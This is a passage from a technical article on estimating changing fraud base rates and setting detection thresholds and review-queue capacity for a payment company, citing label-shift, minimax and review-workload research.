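The corrections above need the new base rate, and a payment company usually learns it late. It discovers many frauds only when a customer complains. Solozobov (2026) puts the wait for disputes, investigations and chargebacks (refunds that a bank claims from the merchant) at 30 to 180 days in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. Early fraud totals can also be too low, as they were for Japan's hijacked brokerage accounts.

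Some labels come quickly, but only for payments the detector has flagged. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. Investigators phone cardholders about the riskiest payments and find out which were fraudulent. Every other payment counts as legitimate unless the customer reports it in the following days. The reviewed payments are therefore far from a random sample. On an ordinary day, the share of frauds among the example company's alerts is about 120 times the base rate.

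The company has a score for every new payment before its label arrives. Label shift leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged, and the company knows both distributions from old labelled data. The new scores are a mixture of these two distributions, and their proportions in the mixture give the new base rate.

### The adjusted count

The number of alerts alone is a bad guide. On an ordinary day the detector flags 0.659% of payments, over three times the true share of frauds. But the company knows how often the detector errs. As before, the alert rate (the share of payments flagged) is recall × q + FPR × (1 − q) at a base rate of q. Solving for q gives the adjusted count:

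q = (alert rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

In the surge, the alert rate is 2.09%, so the estimate is (2.09 − 0.5) / (80 − 0.5), or 2%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper from 1978.

The formula fails if the detector flags frauds and honest payments at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero. A small denominator magnifies every error in the numerator. In an example from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model judges the work of AI agents that handle transactions and recognises only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. If such a judge reported a defect in 10% of cases, the true share could be from 29% to 56%, depending on its recall and the assumed false-positive rate.

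On one dataset the judge reported no defects. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a result of zero can't bound the true rate without human labels. That is a little strong, since with a recall of 20%, no reports in 1,000 cases would put the true rate below about 1.5%. But this bound is only as reliable as the recall figure, which takes human labels to check.

### Black-box shift estimation

Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends the adjusted count to any number of classes. Moreo describes it as a rediscovery of the older method. It has three steps:

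1. On old labelled data, record the share of cases with each combination of prediction and true class. These shares form the confusion matrix, C.
2. On new unlabelled data, record the share of cases with each prediction. These form a list, μ.
3. Solve C · w = μ. Each entry of w is a class's new share of cases divided by its old share.

For the payment company in the surge, this means solving two equations, one for flagged payments and one for the rest:

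0.0016 · w₁ + 0.00499 · w₀ = 0.0209

0.0004 · w₁ + 0.99301 · w₀ = 0.9791

The solution is w₁ = 10 for frauds and w₀ = 0.982 for honest payments. Frauds have become ten times as common. The company needs the odds factor w₁/w₀, about 10.2, to correct its scores.

The equations have a single solution only if the matrix is invertible. With two classes, that again means recall and the false-positive rate must differ. With more classes, no class may produce a pattern of predictions that a mixture of other classes could also produce. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method measures the detector's errors on old data instead of assuming its probabilities are correct. A variant that averages scores instead of counting predictions doesn't need calibration either. Noise in the data can make some estimated shares negative, and practitioners usually set these to zero.

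### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues, whose correction formula appeared earlier, also proposed a way to use it when the new base rate is unknown. The method, expectation-maximisation, starts from the old base rate as a guess and repeats two steps until the guess stops changing:

1. Correct every new score as if the guess were the true base rate.
2. Average the corrected scores, and make the average the next guess.

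Suppose the company's detector gave only two scores, 0.243 to every payment it flags and 0.0004 to the rest, which are the true shares of fraud in the two groups on an ordinary day. In the surge, the guess starts at 0.2%. It rises to 0.55% after one round, then to 1.09%, 1.55% and 1.80%, and reaches 1.99% after seven rounds. When the guess is too low, the average corrected score is above it, so the next guess is higher. The guess settles at 2% because scores corrected to the true base rate are calibrated, so their average equals that rate.

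The final estimate is the base rate that makes the observed scores most probable. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) proved in *EM with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this probability has no lower peaks where the method could get stuck.

The method needs calibrated scores. If the scores averaged 0.3% on old data with a base rate of 0.2%, the estimate would rise even if nothing had changed. Alexandari and colleagues showed that using the average old score as the old base rate prevents this particular error. In their tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and eye scans, expectation-maximisation generally did better than black-box shift estimation, provided they first recalibrated the scores with a method that includes a bias term for each class, since temperature scaling alone wasn't enough.

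In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), Garg, Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to information that black-box shift estimation discards. It counts payments with scores of 0.04 and 0.99 as one alert each, though the second is far stronger evidence of fraud. Expectation-maximisation uses the whole score, and its squared error in their experiments was between a half and a tenth as large. If the detector gives only two scores, counting alerts loses no information and the two methods agree. Garg and colleagues also proved that expectation-maximisation converges to the true base rate as the data grow if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible.

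### What newer comparisons find

Which method is most accurate still depends on calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) compares estimators on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The paper proposes a method that first counts the classes of the most confident predictions. The method then goes through the remaining images in order of confidence, corrects each one's scores with the class shares counted so far, and adds its most probable class to the count. The table gives the mean squared error, in thousandths, of the estimated ratios of new to old class shares. The shifts were extreme, with a few classes often making up most of the images.

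| Recalibration | Confusion matrix | Expectation-maximisation | Incremental update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Temperature scaling with a bias for each class | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Any of these methods is much better than counting predictions without an adjustment, which had an error of 50. The safest choice for someone who can't recalibrate is the confusion-matrix method, used here in a version that damps extreme estimates. Unlike Alexandari and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues got better results for expectation-maximisation when they took the old class shares from label counts instead of average scores.

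The incremental update looks poorly suited to fraud. It counts a payment as fraudulent only if fraud is the more probable class, but the company's flagged payments have an average fraud probability of 24%. It would probably miss many frauds that expectation-maximisation counts in part, by adding each payment's fraud probability to the total.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) tested both older methods on harder problems, with 100 or 1,000 classes and very uneven training data, and each method failed on some of them. The paper measured the divergence between the true and estimated class shares, where zero is perfect. With 100 classes and the most uneven training data, black-box shift estimation had divergences of 0.6 to 3.1, against 0.2 to 0.4 for expectation-maximisation. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, expectation-maximisation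 failed, with a divergence of about 1.5 against 0.3 for black-box shift estimation.

Their own method works like expectation-maximisation, but before averaging, it adds imaginary cases to each class in proportion to the current estimate. This keeps noisy data from moving the estimate too far. The method had a divergence of 0.11 to 0.18 on ImageNet. They report divergences up to 40% lower than those of the best earlier methods.

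A single estimate of the base rate doesn't show how uncertain it is. The method in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* sorts the scores into bins and estimates the base rate together with the score distributions for positives and negatives, so its interval for the base rate gets wider when there are few old labelled cases. The intervals were narrower than those of existing methods when the classifier was good and the labelled set was large compared with the new sample. But they don't account for a change in those distributions, and the labelled sets in the tests were about half positive or more. None of these comparisons includes a single rare class at one case in 500, where a different source of error becomes the largest.

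### A slightly higher false-positive rate

Suppose the detector's false-positive rate drifts from 0.5% to 0.6%, perhaps because a holiday brings more unusual purchases, and the company doesn't notice. That adds about 1,000 false alarms a day, which inflate the adjusted count's estimate of fraud.

| True base rate | Estimate if the FPR has risen to 0.6% | Estimate if the FPR has fallen to 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
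| 0.02% | 0.15% | −0.11% |
| 0.2% | 0.33% | 0.07% |
| 2% | 2.12% | 1.88% |

The error is always about 0.13 percentage points, because the extra 0.1 points of false alarms are divided by 0.795, the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. This hardly matters in the surge, but in the lull it makes the estimate seven times too high. A company that trusted that estimate would leave its threshold close to the ordinary one when the threshold should be much higher.

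Errors in recall do less harm. If recall fell from 80% to 70%, the adjusted count would give 0.17% when the true rate was 0.2%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues make the same point about rare content on Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). Each missed positive lowers the count by at most one, but negatives are so numerous that even a tiny error rate among them can produce more false positives than there are true ones.

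Expectation-maximisation has the same weakness, since it too attributes any rise in scores to a higher base rate. However, the full range of scores allows a check. Under label shift, the new distribution of scores has to be a mixture of the old distributions for frauds and for honest payments. Real frauds would also have added very high scores, so if the extra alerts all have scores just above the threshold, no mixture will fit well. The check fails if the new honest payments resemble fraud across the whole range of scores.

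### Counting confirmed frauds

Investigators' quick labels can be used to estimate the base rate q without knowing the false-positive rate, even though they come from a biased sample. If investigators check every alert, the number of frauds they confirm is recall × q × the number of payments, so dividing that number by recall and by the number of payments gives q. On an ordinary day that is 1,600 / 0.8 / 1,000,000, or 0.2%, and a thousand more false alarms would not change the estimate.

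When there are too many alerts to check them all, the company can estimate the base rate by checking a random sample, multiplying the alert rate by the sample's precision, and dividing by recall. The sample has to be random because precision among the riskiest payments, where Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe investigators working, would be higher than precision across all alerts.

The method still depends on recall, which the company can measure only after the late labels arrive. If criminals find a kind of fraud that the detector never flags, the number of confirmed frauds won't rise.

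### Random audits

An audit of randomly chosen payments depends on neither recall nor the false-positive rate. Its drawback is its size. To estimate a small base rate q to within a margin h with 95% confidence, an audit needs about

n = 1.96² × q / h²

cases. Estimating a rate of 0.2% to within a quarter of its value, or 0.05 percentage points, takes about 30,700 labelled payments. A sample that size contains only about 61 frauds, and the number of frauds is what limits the precision. At a base rate of 0.02%, finding 61 frauds would take about 307,000 payments.

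If the company's investigators can handle the 6,590 alerts of an ordinary day, auditing 30,700 payments would take all their time for nearly five days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues write that companies would not accept having investigators check large numbers of possibly uninteresting payments. Relying on customers' complaints to label the payments instead would bring back the delay.

The audit can be smaller if investigators already check every alert, because it then needs to cover only the payments that the detector passed. By the same formula, a sample of about 6,100 of these would be enough to estimate the total fraud rate to within 0.05 percentage points. That figure is rough, because the sample would contain only two or three frauds.

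At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues draw a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score from an existing model. They weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. If the risk scores get worse, the estimate becomes noisier but remains unbiased, provided every item keeps some chance of selection.

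A language model can label the sample for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. This works better for images and text, which can be compared with a written policy, than for payments, where the evidence is often what the cardholder remembers. The model also produces false positives. If it wrongly labelled one in 1,000 honest payments as fraudulent, the company's 0.2% fraud rate would look like 0.3%.

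Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They are also suspicious of sudden rises, because when violations are rare, labelling errors mostly raise the measured rate. After an alert, they relabel the same items and have experts check the positives that most influence the estimate.

### Base rates that keep moving

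All the methods so far assume that the new base rate stays constant while the company collects data. If it doesn't, the company has to decide how far back to look. A seven-day average is less noisy than a single day's estimate, but after the first day of a surge from 0.2% to 2%, it would be only 0.46%.

Research on online label shift looks for methods that make this choice well without knowing how the rate will move. It judges them by a kind of regret that differs from the one used for thresholds above. Online regret is the total extra loss over many rounds compared with an ideal, and there are two common ideals. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, explain the difference:

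- Static regret compares the method with the best single model for the whole period. A company could score well on it with one compromise threshold that suits neither the surge nor the lull.
- Dynamic regret compares the method with the best model for each round, so a method has to follow the base rate to do well.

Wu and colleagues made the first attempt in 2021. They guaranteed that static regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Bai and colleagues object that the proof assumes the estimated loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with no false low points), which can hardly be true of the loss Wu and colleagues used.

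Bai and colleagues instead guarantee a dynamic regret of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V is the sum of all the changes in the class shares from one round to the next. Dividing by T gives an average of order (V/T)^(1/3) per round. Eight times as much movement over the same period doubles the bound, but the average doesn't shrink to zero if the base rate keeps moving at the same pace. Another version of their method uses past data as a hint and does better when shifts repeat, such as a yearly holiday rush.

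Their method retrains the model as it goes. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that has a guarantee of the same order but leaves the classifier unchanged. In each round, it uses the confusion matrix to estimate the class shares from the new scores. These estimates are right on average but very noisy, so the method averages them over a period that is long while the shares seem stable and short after a jump. It then uses the average in the usual odds correction. The paper also proves that no method can beat this order of regret in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

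These guarantees give a fraud team little assurance. They omit constant factors, they assume label shift, and the bound of Baby and colleagues grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to non-invertible. They also limit only the absolute error in the class shares. An average error of 0.1 percentage points is negligible for ten classes of photographs, but it is half of the company's base rate.

In experiments, adapting reduces errors but misses much of the possible gain. Baby and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds with ten new images each. On CIFAR-10, with class shares that jumped at random, the unadapted classifier got 16% of images wrong. The best earlier methods reduced this to 11% and their own method to 10%, but correcting with the true class shares would have reduced it to 5.4%. When the shares moved smoothly, their method and the best earlier ones all got 11% wrong.

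Hu and Barria's 2025 study includes an online version of their method, which updates its estimate after every case. The divergence was up to 12% lower than for the best earlier methods, though some of those methods did better on the less uneven datasets. Increasing the number of imaginary cases the method adds makes the estimate more accurate but slower to move. The estimate settled after about 1,500 to 2,000 cases with 100 classes, and after 10,000 to 11,000 with 1,000 classes. In these tests, the method started by assuming all classes were equally common and moved towards a fixed target, so the figures don't show how well it would follow a base rate that kept changing.

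### False alarms from drift detectors

Many companies use a drift detector, a program that compares incoming data with a reference sample and raises an alarm if they differ too much, to decide when to look for a new base rate. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares two histograms. Detectors that use it conventionally raise an alarm when it exceeds 0.2.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that did not drift. With 50 cases a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days, because each of its ten bins held only about five cases and the histograms differed by chance. Its false alarms fell to 12 days at 150 cases a day, 1.6 days at 200 and almost none from 250 upwards. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised false alarms on an average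 of fewer than 0.5 of the 30 days at every batch size.

Singh also states that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many tests, greatly reduced false alarms. But in the full results, the counts are identical with and without the correction.

The payment company has enough data to avoid these false alarms, but it has the opposite problem. Singh tested shifts in a feature, people's ages, and a shift in a rare class changes the data far less. Under label shift, the PSI of the scores can't exceed the PSI of the class shares themselves. For a surge from 0.2% to 2%, that is

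(0.02 − 0.002) · ln(0.02/0.002) + (0.98 − 0.998) · ln(0.98/0.998) = 0.042.

With the usual limit of 0.2, the PSI would therefore never detect the surge, no matter how good the company's detector is or how fine the bins are. The alert rate would show it clearly because it more than triples.

A detector that does not use labels can also miss a change completely. Solozobov altered the outcomes but not the features in a set of 1.37 million loans, and the readings of all four monitors tested did not change. They could not have changed, because the monitors use only the features and the model's output.

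### How long it takes to measure a jump

The time the company needs to measure a new base rate depends mostly on how high the rate is. The table gives the amount of data needed to estimate the rate to within a quarter of its value with 95% confidence, assuming that recall and the false-positive rate are known exactly and that payments arrive evenly through the day.

| New base rate | Adjusted count | Confirmed frauds | Random audit |
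|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 payments (7 minutes) | 3,800 payments (6 minutes), with 80 alerts to check | 3,100 payments to check |
| 0.2% | 159,000 payments (4 hours) | 38,400 payments (55 minutes), with 250 alerts to check | 30,700 payments to check |
| 0.02% | 12.5 million payments (12 days) | 384,000 payments (9 hours), with 2,000 alerts to check | 307,000 payments to check |

A surge takes minutes to measure, plus the time investigators need to reach 80 cardholders. The lull takes much longer, especially with the adjusted count, because the few real alerts are hard to distinguish from the false ones. Even 12 days of data would not be enough if the false-positive rate had drifted, since the error from drift doesn't shrink with more data.

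The company also has to estimate recall from payments whose labels are complete, so in a surge it would be dividing this morning's confirmed frauds by a recall figure from one to six months ago.

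## How is headroom built into the threshold and the review queue?

Measuring a new base rate takes anywhere from minutes to weeks, and a company may need even longer to approve a new threshold. In the meantime, the company has to use one threshold, whatever the rate turns out to be. Suppose the payment company knows only that its fraud rate will be between 0.02% and 2%.

To compare thresholds, we need recall and the false-positive rate at each of them, and so far we have them at only one. A simple model fills the gap. Give each payment a number for how suspicious it looks. Suppose these numbers follow a bell curve for honest payments and an identical curve for frauds, centred 3.42 standard deviations higher. If the average honest payment is at zero, a threshold of 2.58 flags 0.5% of honest payments and 80% of frauds, just as the company's detector does. The cheapest threshold at a base rate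 of q is

1.71 + ln((1 − q) / (25q)) / 3.42.

This gives thresholds of about 2.58 on an ordinary day, 3.26 in the lull and 1.91 in the surge. On the company's original scale, these are the thresholds of 0.038, 0.29 and 0.004 given earlier. Real scores rarely follow such tidy curves, so the figures below show only roughly how large the effects are.

### Limiting the highest cost

The most cautious approach is minimax cost, which picks the threshold whose highest possible cost is lowest. A fixed threshold's cost line is highest at one of its two ends, which are the false-positive rate, when there is no fraud, and 25 times the miss rate, when every payment is fraudulent. Lowering the threshold raises the first end and lowers the second, so the best compromise is where the two are equal:

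false-positive rate = 25 × miss rate.

In the model, that happens at a threshold of 0.95. The detector then misses 0.7% of frauds but flags 17% of honest payments. At every base rate, its errors do as much harm as 171 false alarms per 1,000 payments. On an ordinary day, this is worse than letting every payment through, which would do as much harm as 50 false alarms per 1,000.

The reason is that the minimax rule is the best rule for the least favourable base rate, a classical result that Choi and Seo (2025) restate in *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets*. Here that rate is 35%, which the company will never see. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, give an example from direct marketing, where minimising the greatest loss can amount to assuming that there are no potential customers.

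Limiting the range of base rates helps, and *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* builds such limits into the method. For the company, the lowest achievable cost keeps rising as the base rate goes from 0.02% to 2%, so the worst case is always the surge and the minimax threshold is the best threshold for the surge, 1.91. Using it every day would cost 31.6 per 1,000 payments at the ordinary rate, more than twice the usual 15.0.

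### Limiting the worst regret

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues propose minimising the worst regret instead, which leaves out the costs of a surge that no threshold could avoid.

A fixed threshold's regret is always greatest at one end of the range of base rates. As *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) notes, the curve of the best achievable cost is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, and a fixed threshold's cost line touches it at the base rate for which the threshold is best. The regret is the gap between the line and the curve, which grows in both directions from that point.

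The company can find the minimax-regret threshold by making the regrets at the two ends of the base-rate range equal. It should lower the threshold if the regret is greater at 2% and raise it if the regret is greater at 0.02%. The regrets are equal at a threshold of about 2.23, or 0.012 on the original score.

| | Usual threshold (2.58) | Minimax regret (2.23) | Minimax cost for this range (1.91) |
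|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 88% | 93% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Regret per 1,000 payments at 0.02% | 3.3 | 10.8 | 25.9 |
| Regret per 1,000 at 0.2% | 0 | 3.8 | 16.6 |
| Regret per 1,000 at 2% | 44.5 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Cost per 1,000 at 0.2% | 15.0 | 18.8 | 31.6 |
| Alerts per day at 0.2% | 6,590 | 14,700 | 30,200 |

The minimax-regret threshold cuts the worst regret by three-quarters, but the company pays about 25% more on every ordinary day and has more than twice as many alerts.

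This premium is worth paying only if surges are frequent enough, and the minimax calculation ignores their frequency. The lower threshold costs 3.8 more per 1,000 payments on an ordinary day and saves 33.7 in a surge. It therefore lowers the total cost only if at least one day in ten is a surge, and surges must be more frequent than that if there are also lulls. In a lull, the detector would cost 13.5 per 1,000, while letting everything through would cost 5.0. A company that expects one week-long surge a year would be better off with its usual threshold, unless a surge could cause damage that the cost figures leave out, such as bankruptcy.

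The result also depends heavily on the range of base rates. If the company ignored lulls and protected itself only from 0.2% to 2%, the threshold would drop to about 2.15. The worst regret would be 6.0 per 1,000, but the premium on an ordinary day would be 40%. If the range covered every base rate from 0 to 1, minimax regret would give the same threshold as minimax cost. The best achievable cost is zero at base rates of 0 and 1, so cost and regret are equal there. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the two methods coincide whenever correct decisions cost the same in every class.

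Some detectors have only a few possible scores, so no threshold makes the two regrets equal. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues show that choosing randomly between two classifiers for each case can still make the regrets equal. They don't pursue the idea because they rarely needed it in their simulations. A fraud team might also struggle to explain to a customer why a random choice had stopped a payment.

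### Fixing one of the error rates

A designer can also choose a threshold without using the base rate. The Neyman–Pearson rule from classical statistics caps the false-positive rate and picks the threshold that catches the most positives within that cap. The opposite rule caps the miss rate and picks the threshold that flags the fewest negatives.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use a cap on the miss rate to choose instructions for a language model that screens requests to an AI system. In the simpler of their two methods, they first generate candidate instructions. They count how many labelled attacks the model misses with each candidate and calculate an upper confidence bound on its true miss rate, adjusted for testing several candidates. Among the candidates whose bound is under the cap, they choose the one that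 lets the most harmless requests through. On four datasets, the miss rate with the chosen instructions stayed within the cap on new test data.

A guarantee on the share of frauds missed holds at any base rate because it is calculated from frauds alone, but it needs enough of them. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10% of frauds, the company could miss no more than about 84 in a test of 1,000. The guarantee also holds only if future frauds resemble the ones in the test.

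Under label shift, every fixed threshold, including the company's present one, keeps both error rates constant, so these rules are different ways of choosing a threshold. Each threshold is still the cheapest choice only at a particular base rate. In the model, missing exactly 10% of frauds requires a threshold of 2.14, which is cheapest only if 0.92% of payments are fraudulent. A cap is most useful when the limit comes from outside, such as from a regulator or a contract, or when nobody can agree on what a missed case costs.

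### More alerts than reviewers

So far we have assumed that someone reviews every alert. Suppose instead that the company can review only 8,000 payments a day and that any flagged payment nobody reviews goes through. The usual threshold produces 6,590 alerts on an ordinary day, which is within that limit, but 20,900 in a surge.

Hassanzadeh, Dervovic and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, work out what happens next. When alerts outnumber reviews and reviewers take them as they arrive, the share of fraud they catch is

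recall × reviews / alerts.

For the company in a surge, that is 80% × 8,000 / 20,900, or 31%. If reviewers could take the 8,000 highest scores instead, they would catch 39%. The table shows the share of fraud caught with both thresholds:

| Threshold | Ordinary day, order of arrival | Ordinary day, highest scores first | Surge, order of arrival | Surge, highest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
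| Usual (2.58) | 80% | 80% | 31% | 39% |
| Minimax regret (2.23) | 48% | 82% | 23% | 39% |

Lowering the threshold to prepare for a surge in fraud uses up headroom in the review queue. If reviewers take alerts in order of arrival, they catch less fraud with the lower threshold, even during a surge, because weaker alerts fill the queue. On an ordinary day, the lower threshold nearly halves the amount of fraud they catch. If they take alerts in order of score, the lower threshold has almost no effect, because they never reach the extra alerts.

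The limit on reviews also adds more to the loss than the threshold does. In the surge, the usual threshold with unlimited reviews gives a loss of 105 per 1,000 payments, of which 44 is regret. With only 8,000 reviews, done in order of score, the loss rises to about 303. One more review would then have a 95% chance of finding a fraud and would reduce the expected loss by the equivalent of 24 false alarms, compared with 0.7 on an ordinary day. Keeping extra reviewers on call for a surge therefore prevents far more loss than spreading the same hours over the year.

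Reviewing payments strictly in order of score isn't quite possible in practice. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that alerts have to go to investigators immediately, so nobody can wait until the end of the day to rank all the payments. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare two substitutes. One is a fixed threshold, set so that the expected number of alerts equals the number of reviews available. The other is a moving threshold, which is higher when few reviews are left and falls as the end of the day approaches, so that no reviews go unused.

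They tested both on card payments from a public dataset with 3.5% fraud. The share of fraud caught by the moving threshold was within one percentage point of the share that ranking the whole day's payments would have caught, and the fixed threshold's share was within five points. However, they calculated the thresholds from data with the same fraud rate as the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well either works in an unexpected surge. For the company, the fixed threshold that produces 8,000 reviews is 2.49 on an ordinary day and 3.69 in the surge. The company therefore needs a higher threshold in the surge if reviews are limited, but a lower one (1.91) if they aren't.

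Vanderschueren and Verdonck (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, argue that the model should be trained with the limit on reviews in mind. They train a model to rank cases to maximise the expected profit from a limited and uncertain number of reviews. Across a wide variety of data, they report higher profit and precision than with ordinary classification.

Precision among the reviewed payments, a measure Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend, is a poor way to detect an overloaded queue. In the surge, about 99% of the 8,000 highest-scoring payments are fraudulent, but 61% of the fraud would get through if reviewers checked only those.

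### Automatic blocking

A second, higher threshold can shorten the queue by blocking the most suspicious payments without a review. If the company blocked every payment scoring above 3.69 during the surge, it would stop 39% of the fraud. Reviewers could then check the next 8,000 payments by score, which would raise the share of fraud stopped to 70%.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a simulation of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day or an hour at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the transfer goes through, and it can't be reversed. The paper compared a rule that only sends alerts to analysts, a rule that also blocks the highest-scoring transfers, and a queue-aware rule that raises the alert threshold as the queue gets longer.

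| Share of victims' money lost | Six analysts | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 79% | 79% |
| Alerts only | 41% | 53% |
| Alerts and blocking | 12% | 32% |
| Queue-aware alerts | 22% | 31% |

With a full team, blocking was clearly the best rule. With half the team, it lost its advantage over the queue-aware rule because 77% of the blocking rule's alerts expired before anyone looked at them, compared with 12% for the queue-aware rule. The queue-aware rule did better in a first set of runs with four analysts, but ten further runs did not confirm this. The natural next step would be to test a rule that both blocks the highest scores and adapts to the queue, which nobody seems to have done.

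When reviewers worked mattered as much as the number of reviewers. With review hours spread evenly over the day, 52% of the blocking rule's alerts expired. Scheduling the same total hours to match when payments arrive cut this to 2%, at no extra cost.

Zeimarani and colleagues also varied the amount of fraud while keeping the team and the rules the same. When fraud doubled, victims still lost only 12% of their money under the blocking rule. When it rose fivefold, every rule failed, with losses from 37% to 59%. The system's headroom therefore ran out between two and five times the normal rate. These figures come from assumed review times and accuracies, and the simulated criminals' accounts are probably easier to spot than real ones, so real losses would be higher.

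Automatic blocking is risky because no human sees the mistakes. The company would block about 110 honest payments a day at any base rate. These would make up 1% of blocked payments in a surge, 13% on an ordinary day and 59% in the lull. The company should therefore stop blocking automatically when fraud is as rare as in the lull and its reviewers have time to spare. The estimate of 110 relies on the far end of the bell curve, where the model is least reliable. Checking a false-positive rate that low would take at least 26,000 honest payments without a false alarm.

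In the Pix simulation, the blocking rule wrongly refused about 400 transfers in 20 days, nine-tenths of them because of analysts' mistakes. But when Zeimarani and colleagues added so much noise to the scores that many payments tied at the maximum, the rule blocked 423,000 legitimate transfers, and the combined cost of fraud and false blocks was nearly eight times the money at risk.

Customers' complaints offer one check on this. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which deals with the removal of online content, shows that successful appeals give a minimum for the number of wrong removals. This minimum is still valid when many people never appeal, though it is lower. The same is true of blocked payments if staff reverse a block only when it was a mistake. To test this condition, a second reviewer could judge a sample of the reversed cases without knowing the outcome of the appeal.

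### Thresholds prepared in advance

A company that can switch between thresholds can avoid the extra cost of headroom on ordinary days. If it has enough reviewers, it can prepare one threshold of 2.58 for ordinary days and another of 1.91 for surges. The surge threshold becomes cheaper when the base rate rises above about 0.69%. If the company switches at that point, its worst regret for base rates between 0.02% and 2% is 6.4 per 1,000 payments, compared with 10.8 for the minimax-regret threshold.

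The switch between thresholds has to be reasonably quick, because two hours of a surge at the usual threshold produces about as much regret as one ordinary day at the minimax-regret threshold. A surge to 2% takes only minutes to measure, which leaves plenty of time to switch. Deciding whether to change the threshold is likely to be the slow part, so it is important to prepare the thresholds in advance.

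The company could base its trigger on the share of payments scoring above the usual threshold. That share is 0.66% on an ordinary day, 1.05% at the switching point and 2.09% in the surge, or 275, 436 and 871 alerts in an hour with about 42,000 payments. Chance alone would rarely push an ordinary hour above 325 alerts. But a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.9% would also set off the trigger, so reviewers should check a random sample of 50 alerts before the company switches. About 26 of them would be fraudulent at the switching point, compared with about eight if only false alarms had increased.

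The surge setting should expire at a fixed time unless someone renews it. If it is left on by mistake, it more than doubles the cost of an ordinary day and produces about 30,000 alerts. For an attack of unknown length, a day might be a sensible limit. The setting could then be renewed if the attack lasts for months, as the wave of hijacked accounts at Japan's brokers did. To decide whether to renew, the company should keep counting payments above the usual threshold. Alerts at the lower threshold would be a weak guide because 94% of them are false at the ordinary rate.

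A plan to lower the threshold during a surge also needs extra staff or automatic blocking to handle the additional alerts. The surge threshold produces about 46,500 alerts a day, but reviewers can check only 8,000. Because they work in order of score, lowering the threshold alone would not change which alerts they review.

### How reviewers respond to rarer positives

The reviewers' recall may vary with the precision of the queue, even if the detector's recall stays constant. That precision already drops from 24% on an ordinary day to 3% in the lull, and the minimax-regret threshold would lower these figures to 12% and about 1%.

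*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets were present about half the time with searches in which they were much rarer, usually present in 2% to 5% of cases. When targets were rarer, people needed more evidence before saying they had found one, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. The shift in how much evidence they needed was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change, so they had in effect raised their own threshold.

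The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because their data were incomplete.

The best evidence from real work is an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work. With these included, about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12%. False positives rose from 20% to 27%, which could have been chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, but they doubt that motivation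 explains the result, since people should try harder with patients they believe to be real.

If fraud reviewers missed frauds at the same rates, the company's overall recall would be 70% when half the alerts in the queue were real and 56% when 1% were. A system of detector and reviewers can therefore violate the label shift assumption that recall stays constant, even when the detector alone satisfies it. Base rate estimates from confirmed frauds would also be too low during a lull in fraud, because reviewers would confirm a smaller share of the frauds in the queue.

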